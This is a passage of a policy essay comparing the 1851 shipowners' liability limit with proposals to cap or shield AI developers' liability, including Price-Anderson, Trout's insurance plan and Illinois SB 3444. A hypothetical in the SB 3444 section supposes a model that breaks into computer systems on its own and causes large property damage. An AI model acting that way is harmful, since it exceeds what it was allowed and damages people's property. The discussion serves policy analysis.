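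Insurers make a more specific argument. Buglass wrote in *Limitation of Liability from a Marine Insurance Viewpoint* (1979) that they priced policies on the assumption that owners could limit their liability. He cited an estimate, already some years old, that liability premiums might rise by 25 to 30 per cent without the limit. The estimate also supports the critics. If premiums would have had to rise that much just to cover the extra claims, victims were bearing between a fifth and a quarter of the cost of full cover. It also suggests that the industry could have bought full cover at a price far from ruinous, at least for ordinary losses. Very large losses are harder to insure, though the companies behind the *Dali* had cover far above the limit they sought.

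Haycraft puts more weight on the single proceeding, which he credits with settling cases quickly. In the *Deepwater Horizon* litigation, the trial on fault began less than three years after the blowout. The owner of the *El Faro* settled with the crew's families and several hundred cargo owners in about two years. Letulle, who represented property insurers against shipowners, liked the procedure much less because it could force claimants into a distant court and put his clients alongside injury lawyers whose main aim was to get their cases before a state jury. In any case, Congress could keep a single proceeding and drop the cap.

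Defenders add that the limit is hard to obtain. In 1986 a federal appeals court called the owner's burden of proof difficult and often impossible to meet, and said that a great many reported cases had refused the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that abolishing the limit would raise premiums. If owners almost never obtained the limit, insurers would save little from it and would have little reason to charge more without it. Both arguments can be partly true if the limit's main effect is to lower settlements.

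The defence is strongest where the victims had agreed to share the risk. In *Ships Are Different*, Steel borrows the idea of a "closed" situation from another English judge, Lord Mustill. In such a situation, shipowners, cargo owners, charterers and their insurers divide the risk by contract. A cargo owner can insure its goods and bargain over the freight rate, but the drivers who fell from the Sunshine Skyway Bridge could do neither. *Sea History* draws the same contrast using international air travel, where the limit on compensation applies to passengers, who get a warning with their tickets, but not to people on the ground.

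### A higher limit that is harder to break

Most of the parity argument now concerns the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims. Like the British limit in the *Titanic* case, its limits depend on the ship's tonnage, and they are usually far higher than the value of a wreck. In return, owners almost never lose the right to limit their liability. A manager's ordinary carelessness can be enough to lose it under the American rule, but the convention requires the claimant to prove that the owner personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that the loss would probably result. According to Martucci, the American delegation refused to sign, and Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025) confirms that the United States is still not a party.

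The convention is better for victims who would otherwise share an empty fund, but it is less clear whether it makes owners more careful. If the convention's limit for the ship in the $500 million disaster were $100 million and never broke, the precaution would save the owner $50,000, half of what it costs. Under the American rule, an owner with a $10 million fund, enough insurance to pay in full and an even chance of losing the limit would save $127,500, and so would buy the precaution. For owners that can pay, a low limit that breaks easily can therefore encourage more care than a higher one that holds. An owner with only $50 million to lose would not save enough under either rule to justify the precaution.

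### How often owners win

The value of *q* therefore matters a great deal, and the published counts are the obvious place to look for it. With the years from 1976 to 1982 added, the Maritime Law Association counts that Stevenson cites run as follows:

| Years | Limit granted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1976 | 14 of 57 cases | 25% |
| 1976–1982 | 11 of 28 cases | 39% |
| 1982–1996 | 17 of 37 cases | 46% |

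*Is Limitation of Liability an Illusion?*, citing Dewey (2024), describes a gradual trend in the owners' favour since 1976. Haycraft mentions a count of reported cases from 1957 to 2019 that found a steady ratio of 39 per cent failure to 61 per cent success. If "success" means success for owners, the count does not fit the table, which shows owners winning about a third of the time overall. Part of the gap may come from cases in which the court cleared the owner completely.

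Courts do still let shipowners limit their liability. In August 2024 a Texas court limited a foreign shipowner's liability to $18.9 million after its ship hit a dock that cost about $25 million to replace. The captain had worked longer than fatigue rules allowed, but he was off duty at the time, and the court blamed a helmsman who carried out a correct order wrongly.

None of these counts gives the chance that a typical owner would keep the limit, because the two sides usually settle when they can predict the result. Letulle describes a ship that lost power and struck the Riverwalk, a shopping complex in New Orleans. The ship's owner blamed engineers who had left a lever in the wrong position, and if the court had accepted that, Letulle's clients would have recovered less than 40 per cent of their losses. His side then found evidence that the owner had failed to supply lubricating oil the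 crew had asked for. The owner settled for close to the full claim, and no court ruled on the limit. The counts omit claims like that one, as well as weak claims that victims settle for little. Judges therefore decide a disproportionate share of close cases, and owners might win about half of those even if the limit would seldom hold across all claims.

### The *Conception* and the law of 2022

A change in the law allows a more direct test. On 2 September 2019, a night-time fire on the *Conception*, a 75-foot dive boat anchored off Santa Cruz Island, California, killed the 33 passengers and one crew member sleeping below deck. Within five days the owner, Truth Aquatics, petitioned to limit its liability to zero because the burned hull was worth less than nothing. Even if the per-ton minimum for seagoing ships had applied, the fund would have been about $41,000, or roughly $1,200 per death.

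The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator for not ensuring that its crew kept the required night patrol. That is a failure of management, so the owner might well have lost the limit. But the limit was only one of the obstacles to full compensation for the families. The owner was also insolvent and had limited insurance, according to Haycraft, and the families went on to sue the Coast Guard over its inspections of the boat.

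In December 2022 Congress removed the limit for small passenger vessels. *Recent Developments in the Shipowner's Limitation of Liability Act* (Crais, 2022) describes the bill as covering boats under 100 gross tons that carry up to 49 passengers overnight or up to 150 on other trips. Operators soon complained about the cost of insurance. One in Hawaii reported an increase of $40,000 within weeks, and one in Florida reported an increase of $160,000 for its boats and shop combined. Some said their premiums had risen to between two and five times their previous level.

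These figures come from the Diving Equipment and Marketing Association, a trade group that is lobbying to restore the limit for day boats. They are individual reports with no comparison to similar boats that the change did not affect, and insurers might have charged dive boats more after 34 deaths even if Congress had not changed the law. Still, a large rise is plausible. A small boat can be worth very little and carry dozens of people, so the limit had shielded its owner from far more of the risk than it does the owner of a cargo ship. To that extent, the new premiums may cover losses that passengers and their families used to bear.

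Higher premiums do not show that the boats have become safer. To show that, we would need to compare accidents or safety spending before and after 2022, preferably alongside vessels that kept the limit, and Stevenson's account of the change includes no such figures. Even if accidents clearly fell, it would be hard to attribute the fall to liability alone, because the safety board also called for smoke detectors and stricter enforcement on the same boats.

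## Proposals to cap or remove AI developers' liability, compared with the 1851 Act

Congress has set no special limit on what AI developers owe when their models do harm, so the ordinary law of negligence and product liability applies, though how it applies is unclear. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) or on how careful a developer must be. The customer who deploys an agent also shapes what it does. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) names the cloud provider and the user who set the task as other possible defendants.

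Some legislators and scholars would protect developers with a cap, a shield or a safe harbour. Arguments for a cap mostly use nuclear power as the precedent, and writers on AI liability seem not to have used the 1851 Act. In the closest work, *Pushing the limits*, Carey (2024) asks how shipowners' liability limits should apply to vessels that navigate themselves.

### The nuclear cap and a version for AI

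Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could ruin them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. The original statute combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of government money and ended liability there. For large reactors, the industry has since taken over the government's share. After adjustments in 2023 and 2024, the arrangement is as follows:

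1. The operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country owe up to about $166 million per reactor, whichever reactor failed. They pay in yearly instalments of about $25 million.
3. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16.3 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation.

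The money covers anyone who is liable, including the companies that designed or supplied the reactor. Operators also give up the defence that they were not at fault, but only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission did not declare one even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million for that accident, and no accident has yet required money from the second layer.

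*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for companies that train frontier models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not the business that deployed the model. Liability would be capped, and developers would be required to carry insurance.

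A cap seems to bring back the problem critics see in the 1851 Act, where an owner gains nothing by preventing harm above the limit. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay, so victims would get more if lawmakers set the cap well above that level and required developers to carry insurance than they would from unlimited liability that nobody could pay. Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. Trout also argues that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

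That last argument is questionable. If facing the full cost of a catastrophe would lead a developer to train fewer dangerous models, that is arguably part of the purpose of liability. The $200 billion figure may also be out of date. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the AI developer Anthropic had reportedly agreed by May 2026 to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. A $200 billion cap could be less than such a company could pay, although the company's value would probably collapse after a catastrophe, much as a ship's does.

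Spreading the cost would also be harder than in the nuclear industry, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer, or $40 billion to reach a total of $200 billion.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Trout wants compulsory insurance partly to change developers' behaviour. The most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay now for a remote loss. Insurers would also have reason to inspect developers, model the risks and press for stricter rules. The nuclear insurers' pool sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. When one utility ignored warnings from the operators' own safety body, that body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer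 lost their jobs.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that this would work for AI. They draw on cybersecurity, where insurers have struggled to measure the risk and to make their customers more secure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts that insurers often fail in this role. Some have set premiums too low to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

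Trout proposes a narrow mandate under which a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together, would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. With no competitors, the insurer would have less reason to underprice its cover, and it would keep the benefit of its own safety research. A developer could not meet the mandate through an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the question, though the company did not fund the research.

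The nuclear record offers limited support for the plan. A federal agency licenses and inspects every American reactor, which makes it hard to tell how much of the industry's safety comes from its insurers. Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

### The Illinois shield

SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would remove liability for certain disasters and put no fund in its place. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is formally known, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. It covers only "critical harm", which has two parts:

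- The model must cause or materially enable the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage.
- The harm must come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a report on its safety assessments at release. Neither the protocol nor the report would be required if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements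 for such models or by giving a federal agency access for testing.

The bill specifies which topics the protocol must cover but sets no minimum standard for the precautions. A developer could set lax thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish a summary of them and still comply. The developer must describe how it will monitor any model it deploys itself, but its duty to follow the protocol ends at release, so it would not lose the shield merely by failing to monitor the model.

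The thresholds also mean that a developer could owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a developer's managers carelessly skip a safety test, and the model then breaks into computer systems on its own and causes $900 million of property damage. The shield does not apply, and the developer could owe the full amount. If the damage is $1.1 billion, it could owe nothing. The 1851 Act has a similar flaw, since a worse accident can leave a smaller fund, but that fund shrinks with the value of the ship, whereas SB 3444 ends the developer's liability because of the size of the victims' losses.

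OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Cunningham described the bill as the company's initiative. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

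Two law professors who spoke to Munis were equally critical. Anat Lior said that the law typically ignores a defendant's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, so a test of intent or recklessness is a very low standard. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. In his research, Weil argues for strict liability and for punitive damages after accidents that could easily have been much worse. Those damages would make a developer pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe so large that no court could make it pay afterwards.

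In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The company's Caitlin Niedermeyer said it had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor. But Transformer notes that OpenAI had testified for a bill whose central provision was the safe harbor. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its original committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

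OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it, the Daily Herald reported. The law requires large developers to follow a safety framework and, from 2028, to have outside auditors check that they comply. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the state enforces the law and that victims gain no new right to sue. Illinois did not adopt a liability shield for developers.

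### Safe harbours for professional tools and certified models

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect an AI developer from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model at work and a client is harmed, if the developer had disclosed how the model works and where it fails. NBC News reported that the bill would give no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct and would not cover self-driving vehicles. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools.

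This proposal is easier to defend than SB 3444. The professional chooses the tool, can judge its output and usually carries insurance, so an injured client still has someone to sue. But a professional who was not careless may owe nothing, even if the model was defective.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence against injury claims if private bodies approved by the state had certified their models. The value of such a defence depends on how strict the certifiers are, and developers might favour lenient ones. Connecticut's legislature has since passed a voluntary pilot programme for independent bodies that assess AI systems, according to Transformer.

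### Bills that would widen liability

During 2026 much of the activity in Washington moved in the opposite direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. In October a new federal task force warned developers to report security incidents and repair the harm. But lawyers told Eastland that existing law might be too weak for the government to enforce this way.

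Several proposals would strengthen it:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
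- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- An earlier draft, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would create broad liability for developers and for companies that deploy AI, and would override state rules as well, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

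These proposals had not become law by early December 2026, and any bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). In Europe, a directive that takes effect in December makes it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI systems.

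American courts could also widen liability without a new statute. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, urges them to bring a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability into negligence law. In product cases, that doctrine lets a claimant rely on the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect. Extending it to negligence would help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside a model.

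### The terms side by side

| | 1851 Act | Price-Anderson Act | Trout's proposal | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | The shipowner | Reactor operators and anyone else liable for the accident | Frontier developers, and others through exclusive liability | Frontier developers |
| How much stays payable | The ship's value after the accident plus pending freight, with a minimum for some deaths and injuries | About $16.3 billion | Up to a high cap, possibly near $200 billion | Nothing for critical harms |
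| What conduct loses the protection | Fault within the owner's privity or knowledge | None | None specified | Intent or recklessness, or failure to meet the bill's conditions |
| Who must prove it | The owner must disprove privity or knowledge | Does not arise | Does not arise | The bill does not say |
| Is there guaranteed money? | Only the fund, which the owner deposits or secures | Yes, from insurance and shared premiums | Yes, from compulsory insurance | No |
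| Do others remain liable? | Yes, including the crew | Yes, but the same money pays | No | The bill does not say |

The Act and SB 3444 differ most in how they treat careless management. A shipowner can lose the Act's limit on liability because of a senior manager's ordinary negligence. Under SB 3444, a developer would owe nothing even if all its senior managers had been negligent, as long as they were not reckless and the company had met the bill's conditions. SB 3444 therefore removes more of the incentive to manage risk well than the Act does, and it does so for the decisions that managers control most directly.

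Price-Anderson and Trout's proposal also keep the cap when managers are careless, but in exchange they make compensation available to victims up to a large sum, and Trout's rule doesn't require proof of fault. The 1851 Act requires no insurance, though the companies behind the *Dali* had bought it. A developer could qualify for SB 3444's shield without insurance, and if it lost the shield, victims would depend on its remaining assets.

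### How far a model resembles a ship

The Act's limit depends on valuing a single asset, a ship on one voyage, which has a market price. An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once for thousands of customers, and it is unclear which copies or earnings would count toward a limit. A model that cost over $100 million to train might be worth very little after a catastrophe, because the developer would probably have to withdraw it. Applying the 1851 rule literally could therefore leave AI victims with another nearly empty fund. Lawmakers would need to choose the amount of any workable AI cap, as they did in the nuclear statute.

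*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes creating a separate asset through "A-corps", companies built around AI agents, whose human owners would normally risk only their stake. Of the AI proposals, this is the closest in structure to the 1851 Act. It has the same weakness as companies that own a single ship, because the owners might keep little money in an A-corp. The paper replies that courts can already hold the owners of limited companies liable in some circumstances, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if experience showed that owners needed to bear more of the cost.

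AI developers also differ from shipowners in how closely they can supervise. A court that the Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes had in mind a "physically remote shipowner", whereas a developer designs its model, tests it before release and can often monitor its use. A dangerous flaw in the model seems more like a defect in the hull, which can make an owner lose the limit on liability, than like a sailor's mistake.

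The comparison with a distant owner is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot watch or recall every copy, though the developer still chose to release the weights. Distance has also become a weaker argument for limiting shipowners' liability. Carey expects contractors to monitor fleets of uncrewed vessels, so an owner could arrange continuous supervision from shore.

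Finally, the disasters SB 3444 covers would largely harm people who have no contract with the developer and so cannot divide the risk by contract, as shipowners and cargo owners do. A business that buys access to a model can negotiate terms or buy insurance against the model's failures, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with the model's help may never have used AI.
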